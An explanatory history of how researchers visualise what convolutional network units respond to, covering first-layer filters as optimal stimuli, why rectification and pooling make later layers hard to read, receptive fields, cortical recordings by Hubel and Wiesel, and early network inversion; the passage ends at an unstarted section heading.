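# Visualising the internal representations of convolutional networks in image space: a history of the problem

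## How a convolutional layer works, and why first-layer filters can be read as pictures

A convolutional neural network processes an image through a series of layers, each of which turns one block of numbers into another. In a network that classifies photographs, the last block holds one score per category. People choose the number and size of the layers, but training on example images sets the weights that determine what each layer computes, so nobody knows in advance what a given number in the middle of the network represents. Visualising internal representations means finding out by looking for the pattern of pixels that corresponds to it.

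Researchers ran small networks backwards for this purpose as early as 1986. The problem drew far more attention after 2012, when convolutional networks came to dominate computer vision. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) dates that dominance to about 2012–2020, after which transformers, a different kind of network, took over.

The first layer of a convolutional network is easy to visualise. Its weights apply directly to pixels, so one can print them as small colour pictures. The way a convolutional layer computes explains why this works and why the first layer is a special case.

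### Filters, channels and units

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built the network, now usually known as AlexNet, that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Its input is a colour photograph in the form of three grids of numbers, which give the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel. According to Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, a set of course notes, each grid measures 227×227. (The original paper gives 224, a size that does not fit the rest of the arithmetic; the notes guess that Krizhevsky added a border of zeros and did not mention it.)

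A filter, or kernel, is a small array of learned weights that the layer slides over its input. In AlexNet's first layer, each filter covers 11×11 pixels in all three colours, so it has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. At each position, the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the products and adds a learned number called the bias. It then moves the filter four pixels along, a step size called the stride, and repeats the calculation. The input is 227 pixels wide and high, so the filter fits at (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction and produces a 55×55 grid of responses, called a channel or feature map. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters and therefore 96 channels.

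A unit is one channel's response at one position, and its activation is the value of that response for a given image. The first layer has 55 × 55 × 96 = 290,400 units. According to Stanford CS231n, the layer would need about 106 million parameters if each unit had its own weights. It needs 34,944 because all the units in a channel share one filter. Sharing is justified because a horizontal edge is as worth detecting in one corner of a photograph as in another. It also makes the layer easier to inspect, since 96 pictures, one per filter, are enough to describe all 290,400 units.

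After the weighted sums, rectification (ReLU) replaces every negative response with zero. Max pooling keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood of a channel, which shrinks the grid and discards that response's exact position. The next layer's filters extend through all the resulting channels, much as the first layer's filters extend through all the colour channels.

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the image that can affect it. For a first-layer unit this is just the 11×11 patch under its filter. Further up it grows: a pooling window three units wide and three high takes in patches that start 0, 4 and 8 pixels along, so it covers 19×19 pixels. (The Stanford notes use "receptive field" for the size of the filter itself, which comes to the same thing only in the first layer.)

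### The best patch is the filter itself

A first-layer filter has the same shape as a patch of the image, with one weight for each colour at each pixel. To display it, one maps the weights to screen brightness, typically with zero as mid-grey, positive weights brighter and negative ones darker. As Guerzhoy (2016) explains in *Understanding How ConvNets See*, the colours then show how strongly the unit weighs red, green and blue at each point. A yellow spot, for example, marks a place where red and green raise the response more than blue does.

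That a filter can be displayed does not yet make the display informative. The reason it is comes from a short piece of algebra. Write the patch under the filter as a list of numbers x, and the filter as a list w in the same order. Before rectification the response is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₆₃x₃₆₃ + b.

Doubling the contrast of the patch doubles w·x, so the question of which patch gives the largest response has no answer until one limits the size of the patch. The usual measure of size is the norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of the squared values. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

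w·x ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x‖,

with equality only when x is a positive multiple of w (or zero). The proof takes a line. Let u = w/‖w‖ and v = x/‖x‖, which both have norm 1. Then 0 ≤ ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 u·v, so u·v can be at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if u and v are the same. Among all patches of norm ρ, the one that excites the unit most is therefore ρw/‖w‖: the filter itself, made stronger or weaker to fit the limit. Rectification leaves this winner in place as long as its response is above zero. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, use this fact as the simplest case of the optimal stimulus, the input of fixed size that gives a unit its largest response.

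For example, a 3×3 greyscale filter might have weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right, with a bias of zero. Its norm is √6, about 2.45. Every patch in the table has the same norm when brightness is measured from mid-grey, so no response can exceed √6 × √6 = 6.

| Patch (three rows, top to bottom) | Appearance | w·x | After rectification |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 0 1 / −1 0 1 / −1 0 1 | vertical edge, dark to light | 6 | 6 |
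| 0 0 1.41 / 0 0 1.41 / 0 0 1.41 | bright bar at the right | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 0 1 1 / −1 0 1 / −1 −1 0 | slanted edge | 4 | 4 |
| −1 −1 −1 / 0 0 0 / 1 1 1 | horizontal edge | 0 | 0 |
| 0.82 in all nine places | even brightness | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 −1 / 1 0 −1 / 1 0 −1 | vertical edge, light to dark | −6 | 0 |

The patch that matches the filter produces the largest response. Because the weights sum to zero, the response depends only on the difference between right and left, not on overall brightness. After rectification, the unit gives the same output for an edge of the opposite polarity as for a blank patch, so a layer needs a second filter with the signs reversed to detect both polarities.

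The table also shows how little a single activation reveals about the patch that caused it. The slanted edge would also score 6 if its contrast were one and a half times as high. In AlexNet's first layer, a patch can vary in 363 independent ways, and 362 of them leave a given unit's weighted sum unchanged. But the filter's 363 weights and the bias fully describe the unit, because they are enough to compute its response to any patch.

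### What training puts into the filters

Before training, the weights are random and their pictures look like noise. Training on photographs turns most of them into one of two things: stripes or edges at some orientation, or soft blobs of colour, often with one colour set against its opposite. The striped ones resemble Gabor functions, which are waves under a bell-shaped envelope. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the form

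G(x, y) = A · exp(−(x² + y²)/2σ²) · cos(2π(x cos θ + y sin θ)/λ − φ).

Here x and y are the coordinates within the filter and A is the overall strength. The angle θ sets the wave's direction, λ is the wavelength, and σ is the width of the envelope. The phase φ sets the pattern at the centre, which is a bright bar with dark flanks at φ = 0 and an edge between a dark side and a light side at φ = π/2. With σ at 2.2 pixels, one of the values in that paper, the envelope falls below a tenth of its height five pixels from the centre, so the pattern fits inside an 11×11 filter.

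Such filters were familiar long before AlexNet. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had recorded how simple cells in the visual cortex respond to bars and edges, and Gabor functions are a standard description of these cells. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, obtained similar patterns from unlabelled photographs. They described each image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions (small pictures that the method adjusts) and minimised two quantities together: the squared error of the reconstruction, and a penalty that grows when many weights are active at once. From ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest, cut into patches of 16×16 pixels, the method produced 192 basis functions. Nearly all were confined to a small area, had an orientation, and responded to a limited range of stripe widths.

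Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which patches vary most, instead gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. Olshausen and Field attributed the difference to structure in natural images, especially edges, that correlations between pairs of pixels cannot capture.

They also probed each coefficient with single bright spots, as a physiologist would probe a cell, and compared the resulting map with the basis function. The two were very similar but not identical, because the penalty makes the coefficients compete and so makes each more selective. Even one mild non-linearity therefore makes the picture of the weights differ slightly from the measured response.

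AlexNet's filters look much like those of independent component analysis, a close relative of sparse coding that searches for projections of the data whose distribution is as far from a Gaussian bell curve as possible. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, followed the first layers of three networks during training on ImageNet. Early on, the filters' responses to image patches were nearly Gaussian. Between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps they became sharply non-Gaussian, and in AlexNet, whose filters the researchers also visualised during training, the Gabor shapes formed at the same time. This links the shapes to the statistics of photographs. However, they write that how ordinary training of a whole deep network arrives at these shapes "remains a key question".

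### How regularly the same filters return

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) reported in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that Gabor-like filters and colour blobs appeared across different image collections and very different training objectives, with and without labels. They appeared so reliably, the paper said, that any other result made practitioners suspect a bug or badly chosen settings.

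They also tested how much the first layer depends on the task. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves of 500, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the lowest layers of one network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on the other half's categories. The new network did almost as well as one trained entirely on its own categories when they copied only the first one or two layers, but accuracy fell when they copied more. Filters that these early layers learn from one set of objects evidently work about equally well for another, at least when both sets come from the same pool of photographs.

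In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) quantified this regularity by measuring how much weight a whole set of filters places on each spatial frequency, from broad gradients to fine texture. These profiles correlated at 0.97 or higher between networks that started from different random weights, and at 0.80 to 0.92 between two different architectures. The correlation between a trained network and its random starting point was near zero. Networks trained on randomly assigned labels, which carry no information about objects, ended up with nearly the same profile as networks trained on the true labels. However, the measure does not capture how the layer divides the frequencies among individual filters, so two sets of filters can share a profile and look quite different when printed.

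*Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) points out that artificial systems do not always learn localised filters. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, show one way this happens. In contrastive learning, a network receives altered copies of unlabelled images and has to give similar outputs for two copies of the same image and different outputs for different images. They trained networks with a single convolutional layer of 11×11 filters. When the alterations were simple, such as a shifted crop, most of the filters became plain waves across the entire patch, with no envelope. Stronger alterations like those used in the best systems, which varied the size and shape of the crop and distorted the colours, gave much more localised filters. The envelope therefore depends more on the training task than the wave does.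 On colour images with simple alterations, each filter used only one of three channels, roughly grey, red against green, and blue against yellow. These combinations remove the correlations between red, green and blue in natural photographs, which suggests why the blobs so often pair opposite colours.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) provides a weaker exception. Its networks, trained on the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10, had patches of opposed colours in their first layer and no clear Gabor patterns. But so did the untrained network in that comparison, so training may have changed the filters very little.

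### What a readable filter leaves open

The evidence is mixed on whether a network needs edge filters in order to build objects from edges. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) forced the early filters of several networks to be Gabor functions and found accuracies close to the usual ones, so the Gabor form is sufficient, but it may not be necessary. Chowers and Weiss froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the layers above it on CIFAR-10. The performance of deep networks hardly changed, because the later layers learned different weights that compensated for the noise from the first layer.

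Yosinski and colleagues had found the opposite on ImageNet, where random filters in just the first layer reduced accuracy, though they acknowledged that better settings might have narrowed the gap. The two experiments differ in data, depth and filter size. A patch of 3×3 pixels in three colours holds only 27 numbers, and 64 random filters, a common number in such networks, together preserve nearly all of that information. AlexNet's 96 filters reduce 363 numbers to 96 at each position, so the choice of filters plausibly matters more.

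Filter size also limits how much can be read from these pictures. AlexNet's 11×11 filters are large enough to show a recognisable stripe. Many later networks begin with 3×3 filters. The same algebra applies to them, but nine pixels can show little detail.

When the picture is clear, it can still help check training, and Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus redesigned AlexNet's first layer after inspecting it. But the picture shows only the pattern a unit responds to most strongly, not how later layers use that response. Two networks could have the same 96 filters and use them differently. Whether a vertical edge counts towards a door frame or a cat's whisker, or is ignored, depends on the second layer's weights for that filter's channel.

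## Why the second and later layers cannot be read in the same way

A first-layer filter can be viewed as a picture because it has one weight for each colour at each pixel, but no filter in a later layer has that form. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) noted that people who visualised features mostly stopped at the first layer, where they could still project to pixels. Later layers present several obstacles, and a method that solves one usually doesn't solve the others.

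### The weights lie on channels, not colours

AlexNet's second layer has 256 filters, each with 5×5×48 = 1,200 weights. The depth is 48 rather than 96 because Krizhevsky split the network across two graphics processors, and each second-layer filter receives only the 48 channels on its own processor. A screen can combine three colour channels into one picture, but not 48. One can instead draw each 5×5 slice of weights as a small grey square, which gives 48 squares for one filter and 256 × 48 = 12,288 for the layer.

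A light cell in one of these squares means that the unit's response rises when a particular channel is active at a particular position. Whether that channel responds to red spots or slanted edges depends on its own filter, one layer down. The order of the squares does not help interpret them either. In a network built only from convolution, rectification and pooling, shuffling a layer's channels does not change the outputs if the slices of the next layer's filters are shuffled to match.

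Slides from a Georgia Tech course on deep learning show such squares for a small network. Its second layer has 20 filters, each covering 16 channels, so showing them all takes 320 squares. Selvaraju expresses the common view in *Visualizing CNNs*, a lecture at the same university, that pictures of higher filters are possible but "not that interesting".

*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, which are complete but hard to follow until somebody works out what each stored value stands for. One shortcut in the paper reduces a filter's many input channels to three combinations and shows them as red, green and blue. It produced clean spatial patterns when applied to InceptionV1, a later and deeper network than AlexNet. The method is a quick check that training has worked, but the colours no longer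 stand for anything in the image.

To interpret the weights, Voss and colleagues displayed them beside pictures of what the channels in the layer below respond to. For a unit that detects cars, this showed window features in the upper part of the filter and wheel features in the lower part. The method works if one already has good pictures of the lower channels. For a second-layer unit, these are the first-layer filters, but for a fifth-layer unit one needs pictures of the fourth-layer channels, which present the same problem.

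### Multiplying the layers out

If the network were linear, there would be an easy way down to the pixels. Let x be the list of all pixels that can reach a second-layer unit. Let wᵢ be the filter of the i-th first-layer unit beneath it, padded with zeros to the length of x, and let vᵢ be the weight that the second-layer unit gives to that response. Without rectification or pooling, the second-layer response is

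Σ vᵢ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) + d = (Σ vᵢwᵢ)·x + constant,

where d is the second-layer bias. The sum in brackets on the right is an ordinary pixel filter. One gets it by shifting each first-layer filter to its proper position, multiplying it by its weight and adding up the results. With AlexNet's filter sizes it would measure 11 + 4 × 4 = 27 pixels each way, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument it would be the unit's optimal stimulus. The same procedure would collapse any number of layers into one. But a linear network of many layers could then compute nothing that a single layer cannot, so there would be little reason to build it. Rectification is what makes the extra layers worth having, and it also breaks the calculation.

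A unit with only two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, is enough to show how. The first layer has two filters, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with biases of zero. Each response passes through rectification, and the second layer adds the two:

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) = |x₁ − x₂|.

| Pixels (x₁, x₂), measured from mid-grey | First filter, rectified | Second filter, rectified | Second-layer unit | Same unit without rectification |
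|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), light to dark | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1), dark to light | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0), weaker edge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1), even brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The unit detects an edge of either polarity, but the weighted sum of its filters is (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0), a blank picture, which suggests that the unit responds to nothing.

Choosing better weights for the sum would not help, because this unit has no single best picture. Among pixel pairs of norm 1, its two optimal stimuli are roughly (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each produces a response of 1.41, and their average is also blank.

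The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality still holds in the second layer, but there it applies to activations. The second-layer weights here are (1, 1), so among pairs of activations with a fixed norm, two equal positive values would excite the unit most. No image can produce them, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. A later filter thus describes an ideal set of activations, but there may be no image that produces it.

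The same cancellation occurs in trained networks. InceptionV1 has units that respond where fine texture meets a smooth area, with the texture on one particular side. Voss and colleagues found boundary detectors in later layers that combine these units and respond whichever side the texture is on. A texture-sensitive channel two layers below one of these detectors strongly affects the units in between, exciting some and inhibiting others. When they multiplied the weights out, the two effects cancelled, so the detector appeared to have almost no connection to the channel.

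In other cases, the linear product was a fair summary. For a unit that detects black-and-white patterns at the centre of its field, it revealed a combined preference, one layer further back, for the absence of colour there. But a value near zero can mean either that a lower channel is irrelevant or that it matters in two opposite ways, and the product alone does not show which. Researchers did publish drawings of higher filters as weighted sums, but Erhan and colleagues objected that this method bypasses the non-linearities between layers.

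### What pooling discards

After AlexNet's first layer, max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each window of 3×3 units. If a window outputs 5, that value may have come from any of the nine positions, and the other eight activations may have been anything from 0 to 5. Neighbouring first-layer units are four pixels apart, so an edge can move by up to eight pixels without changing the pooled value, provided the strongest response stays inside the window.

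Many different images can therefore produce the same pooled value. A single picture shows only one of them, and doesn't show how different the others are. Zeiler and Fergus call max pooling non-invertible for this reason, and their deconvnet works around the problem by recording the position of each maximum in variables called switches.

A layer as a whole retains more information about position than any one of its units, because the pooling windows overlap. Take one row of a channel, with windows over positions 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7. A single activation of 5 at position 3 gives pooled values of 5, 5 and 0, while the same activation at position 4 gives 0, 5 and 0, so the pooled values can locate a single activation. But two activations of 5, at positions 2 and 4, also give 5, 5 and 0, so position becomes ambiguous again when several parts of the image excite the channel.

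Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, tested how much information about position survives pooling in practice, using a network almost identical to AlexNet. They trained simple linear classifiers to name points on objects, such as a cat's left eye, from the activations of one layer at that point. Classifiers using the fourth convolutional layer averaged 56% correct over twenty categories of object, compared with a best result of 51% using SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edge directions. For many points, the classifier could also distinguish positions more finely than the 16-pixel spacing between units. Pooling had therefore not erased information about position from the layer, even though a single pooled activation contains little of it.

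Zeiler and Fergus measured the overall effect of the layers by shifting, enlarging and rotating five photographs and comparing the activations before and after. Small changes to the photographs altered the first layer's activations greatly and the top layer's much less. The network's final output was stable under shifts and changes of size, but generally not under rotation. A single still image of a higher unit's preferred pattern cannot convey this kind of tolerance.

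### A pixel filter that changes with the image

Rectification and max pooling are piecewise linear. For any particular image, each rectified unit is either on or off, and each pooling window passes on its largest input. As long as a change to the image doesn't alter which units are on or which inputs are largest, the network behaves exactly like a linear one, and each unit has a pixel filter.

This filter is the unit's gradient: the rate at which the response rises with each pixel. Erhan and colleagues wrote it out for a two-layer network with smooth, S-shaped units. The version for rectified units, without pooling, is

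g(x) = Σ mᵢ(x) vᵢwᵢ, with mᵢ(x) = 1 if wᵢ·x + bᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise.

g is the weighted sum from before, but without the first-layer units that are off. For the two-pixel unit, g is (1, −1) when the left pixel is brighter and (−1, 1) when the right one is. The blank picture would be correct only if both first-layer units were on together, which never happens.

If there were only two filters, one could print both. But a second-layer unit in AlexNet receives 1,200 activations, each of which can be on or off, allowing 2¹²⁰⁰ combinations, or more than 10³⁶¹. Many of these cannot occur, but far too many remain to print, and the number grows further because max pooling can select different activations. AlexNet also rescales its early activations according to those of neighbouring channels, so even within one combination its behaviour is not perfectly linear.

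In practice, one fixes an image and draws the filter that applies there. Selvaraju introduces this idea with the question "What if our model was linear?" and then replaces the network's output near an image x₀ with its first-order approximation, f(x₀) + f′(x₀)(x − x₀). This approximation describes how small changes to x₀ would affect the output, but it can be quite wrong for a different image, for which other units are on.

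### How much of the image reaches a unit

Each layer also widens the region of the image that matters. Write k for the width of a layer's window and j for the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring inputs to that layer. A window of k inputs extends (k − 1)j pixels further than a single input does, so each layer adds that amount to the receptive field. The distance j is the product of the strides of all the layers below. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, put this into one formula for a network of L layers with strides s₁, s₂ and so on:

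r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁, summed over l = 1 to L.

For AlexNet it gives the following widths.

| Layer | Window k | Stride | Input spacing j (pixels) | Pixels added, (k − 1)j | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Pooling 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 |
| Pooling 2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 |
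| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 |
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 |

Long and colleagues list the same sizes for the five convolutional layers, but the sizes depend on exactly how the network is built. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) gives 11, 47, 87, 119 and 151 for its version of AlexNet, which matches the formula if the pooling windows are two units wide.

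A fifth-layer unit can depend on 163 × 163 pixels, about half the area of the photograph. With three colour values per pixel, that is 79,707 numbers, while the unit's own filter has only 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 weights. In the first layer, both counts are 363. The layers below the fifth-layer unit therefore mostly determine what it responds to. The larger region can also contain whole objects, which vary in pose, size and background in ways that an 11-pixel edge does not.

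In later networks, the receptive field no longer limits how much of the image a unit can respond to. Araujo and colleagues calculate that it is 483 pixels wide for the final layer of ResNet-50 and 3,039 for that of Inception-ResNet-v2, much wider than the photographs these networks usually process.

These widths are upper limits, and the pixels within them do not affect the unit equally. A central pixel has more routes to the unit than a pixel at the edge. For example, with two layers of filters three inputs wide and a stride of one, the five pixels in the receptive field have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 routes. With more layers, the distribution of routes becomes bell-shaped. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that influence follows a Gaussian curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical area.

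Measurements on AlexNet's architecture gave a similar result. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues took the images that excited a unit most, out of a set of 200,000, and made about 5,000 copies of each, with an 11×11 patch covered at a different position in each copy. They recorded how much each patch changed the activation, then aligned and averaged the resulting maps. In a network trained on ImageNet, the regions that mattered averaged 37 pixels across after the second pooling step, compared with 67 in theory. They averaged 60 pixels compared with 131 at the fourth convolutional layer, and 70 compared with 195 after the last pooling step. Units differed widely, with a spread of about 22 pixels around that last average.

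This makes the problem smaller, but it does not make the filters readable. It also means that a photograph cropped to a unit's whole theoretical receptive field shows much that had little effect on the unit. Long and colleagues saw this when they replaced each 16×16 patch of a photograph with an average of the patches with the most similar activations, from a collection of at least a million. The replacements resembled the centres of the receptive fields. A cat's eyes and nose were replaced by other eyes and noses of different colours and shapes, with more variety in deeper layers.

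### Maps of activations show where, not what

Since the weights are hard to read, one might display the activations instead. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, built a program that does this live from a webcam. It shows the fifth convolutional layer of a network nearly identical to AlexNet as a 16×16 grid of grey maps, one for each of the 256 channels. Each map has 13×13 cells, and each cell is one unit, drawn brighter the more active it is. The maps have the same layout as the input image, so a bright cell at the upper left means that something towards the upper left of the scene excited the channel.

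The map cannot show what the channel responded to, because each cell holds a single number, which has the same form whether the channel detects wheels or writing. To find out, a person has to change the scene and watch the map. Yosinski and colleagues discovered this way that channel 151 responds to faces, though ImageNet has no category for faces. They moved about in front of the camera and also tried photographs, and the response persisted across changes of size, pose and lighting. The nine training images that excited the channel most all showed human faces, but it also responded to a cat and to lions.

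This kind of exploration is useful, but it tests only the ideas that occur to the person at the camera. It also assumes that each channel corresponds to one feature, when several channels may represent a feature together. In AlexNet's last three layers, the activations don't even show where a feature is in the image, because every unit receives input from the entire layer below. These units have no spatial order, so a grid of their activations is just a list split into rows. In the same program, webcam noise alone made the activations in these layers fluctuate.

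### Four questions a picture might answer

For a linear unit, one printed filter explains nearly everything about the response. The filter is the optimal stimulus, it determines which changes to the image leave the response unchanged, and multiplying it by the pixels of a given photograph gives each pixel's contribution. Once the layers are non-linear, these are three separate questions, and each needs its own picture. The two-pixel unit is simple enough that all three can be answered for it.

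| Question | Answer for the two-pixel unit |
|---|---|
| What excites the unit most? | Two opposite stimuli, equally: left light and right dark, or the reverse |
| What range of things excites it? | Any two unequal pixels; all pairs with the same absolute difference give the same response |
| What in this image excited it? | For the pixels (3, 1), the left one being brighter than the right by 2 |
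| What information does the layer keep? | The first layer keeps the difference and its sign but loses the average brightness; the second layer also loses the sign |

The questions also require different material. Searching for an optimal stimulus requires only the trained network, whereas explaining a response to a photograph also requires the photograph. Yosinski and colleagues distinguish network-centred from dataset-centred methods on this basis, and they separate both from studies of a whole layer, since what a unit contributes depends on the units around it. Studying what information a layer keeps means studying the whole layer. In the example, the first-layer units preserve the sign of the difference only as a pair, because either one alone gives zero for half of all edges.

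Zeiler and Fergus objected to earlier work because finding the stimulus that excites a unit most gives no information about its invariances, the range of things that excite it. Channel 2 in the fifth layer of Yosinski and colleagues' network shows how much the two can differ. The nine images that excited it most suggested that it detected dog faces, and none contained flowers. Yet when the program processed a photograph of a cat on a flowered blanket, the channel responded to the flowers.

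## Before deep networks: recordings from neurons and running small networks backwards, 1959–1999

Physiologists faced the same problem decades before anyone trained a convolutional network. They could not read a cell's weights, so they showed an animal patterns of light and recorded which ones made the cell fire. This worked well for cells early in the visual pathway but much less well for those further along. From 1986, people who trained small artificial networks could choose a response and calculate an input that would produce it, because they knew every weight.

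### Cells that spots of light can map, and cells they cannot

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, recorded from single cells in the first visual area of the cortex (V1). They shone a small spot of light at one place after another and marked where it made the cell fire faster and where it suppressed firing. They studied 45 cells closely, for two to nine hours each. One cell had an upright excitatory strip with inhibitory areas on both sides. An upright slit of light over the strip, 1° wide and 8° long, made the cell fire strongly. A horizontal slit across the strip had no effect because it covered more of the inhibitory areas. An 8° spot over the whole receptive field also had no effect.

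Such a map is like an image of a first-layer filter. If the cell only adds and subtracts light, the map is enough to predict its response to any shape. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) classed 233 of 303 cells as "simple", largely because such predictions usually worked.

The other 70 cells, the "complex" ones, had no usable map. One did not respond to round spots of any size. After trying many shapes, Hubel and Wiesel found that it responded to a thin horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field 3° across. The response fell off quickly as the slit widened, although, judging by the simple cells, a wider slit should have excited it more. Another cell hardly responded to anything the projector could show, but fired vigorously at a black rectangle, such as a piece of tape, against the bright screen. Without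 maps, Hubel and Wiesel had to search by trial and error, and they warned that this could make a cell's best stimulus seem simpler or more complicated than it was.

They proposed that a complex cell receives input from several simple cells with the same orientation and staggered positions, so that an edge at any of those positions excites at least one of them. The two-pixel unit |x₁ − x₂| has a similar design, but it combines opposite polarities instead of different positions. Its responses to single spots are also misleading, because it responds to light on either pixel but not to equal light on both.

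### A second visual area with no known best stimulus

Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, reported that V1 cells behave very much the same in monkeys as in cats. V1 sends its signals to a second area, V2, which physiologists have studied mostly in macaque monkeys. V2 is as large as V1, but when Boynton and Hegdé (2004) made a rough count in *Visual Cortex*, they found about ten published electrophysiological studies of V1 for every one of V2. They suspected that V2 was studied less because researchers lacked a good stimulus for it. Researchers had tried intersections, arcs, circles and various gratings on V2 cells, but none had excited them in a way that made the cells' purpose obvious.

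Ito and Komatsu (2004) made the measurement that modellers later used as a benchmark, in *Representation of Angles Embedded within Contour Stimuli in Area V2*. They drew two straight lines from the centre of a cell's receptive field out past its edge, each in one of 12 directions, which allows 66 pairs. One can arrange the responses in a grid, with one line's direction along the rows and the other's along the columns. A cell that responds to a line in a particular direction, whatever the direction of the other line, produces a stripe along a row or column, while a cell that responds to a particular size of angle, whichever way it points, produces a diagonal stripe.

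Of 114 cells, 91 responded selectively to these stimuli, and 41 preferred angles between 60° and 150° over straight lines and sharp corners. Ito and Komatsu thought it unlikely that these cells were corner detectors, because a typical cell's preferred angle contained a line that it also preferred alone, and the best angle excited the cells no more than the best single line did. Boynton and Hegdé reproduced one cell's grid by adding the responses of two model V1 cells, each a linear filter with its own orientation.

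Their sum does not explain all V2 responses. Some cells responded to a combination of lines but not to the lines separately, and the model cells were less selective for curved arcs than real ones. The experiment also does not establish a V2 cell's optimal stimulus, because it identifies only the best of 66 drawings that the experimenters chose in advance. In 2007, *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, by Lee, Ekanadham and Ng, used the experiment's measurements to test an artificial second layer.

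Artificial networks can be studied in this way too, and more thoroughly, because every cell can be recorded. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, described an early relative of the convolutional network that learned without labels. Like a physiologist, he characterised the cells of its last layer by the patterns that excited them. After training, each pattern excited only one of these cells, and that cell responded to no other pattern. This held wherever the pattern appeared and even if its shape or size changed slightly. These results describe how the last layer responds to a handful of known patterns, but they don't show what cells in the intermediate layers respond to or how the last layer would respond to untested patterns.

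### Holding the weights fixed and changing the input

Back-propagation works backwards from the error at a network's output to calculate how each weight should change to reduce it. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a Connectionist Network Mapping by Back-Propagation of Error*, pointed out that the same calculation can adjust the input instead. Running a network forwards finds the output from the input and the weights, while training finds the weights from inputs and desired outputs. Network inversion finds an input from the weights and a desired output.

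Williams left out the mathematics for brevity, but it is short. Let f(x) be the network's output for the input x, and let t be the output one wants. The error is half the squared distance between them,

E(x) = ½ Σₖ (fₖ(x) − tₖ)²,

and each step moves the input a little way downhill:

x ← x − η ∂E/∂x.

The number η sets the size of the step. For a network with one hidden layer, the gradient takes three calculations. Write vₖⱼ for the weight from hidden unit j to output k, wⱼᵢ for the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and s′ for the slope of a unit's S-shaped response curve at its current activation. Then

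δₖ = (fₖ − tₖ) s′ₖ, δⱼ = s′ⱼ Σₖ vₖⱼδₖ, ∂E/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢδⱼ.

The first two are the same in training, but the last differs. To train the weight wⱼᵢ, one multiplies δⱼ by the input xᵢ, whereas to invert the network, one multiplies δⱼ by the weight and sums over the hidden units. *The Algorithm* (1995), a page from the manual of the neural-network simulator SNNS, describes a version that starts with a uniform input and stops once the output is within a chosen distance of the target.

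Williams tried this on a simplified version of NETtalk, a network that reads text aloud by taking in seven characters at a time and giving the speech sound for the middle one. His version had a window of three characters and a vocabulary of seven words: *can*, *car*, *con*, *wan*, *war*, *was* and *won*. (Linden (1992) says in *Re: Network Inversion*, a short history of the method posted to Usenet, that Williams used the NETtalk database itself.) Running the network backwards meant spelling a word from its sounds. Williams set every undetermined letter unit to 0.1, took one sound as the target, made about 50 adjustments with η at 0.1, and read off the most active letter in each position. He then shifted the letters one place to the left and presented the next sound.

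*Won* and *was* begin with the same two sounds. After the vowel, the most active letters were *w*, *o* and *s*, which do not spell a word the network had learned. They mix two valid answers, since the *o* fits *won* and the *s* fits *was*. The method still worked, and when the final sound arrived the network settled on the right vowel in each case, changing *o* to *a* for *was*. Reading off only the most active letters also hid how unlike a real word the activations could be, because any set of activations comes out as three letters.

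### Many inputs for one output

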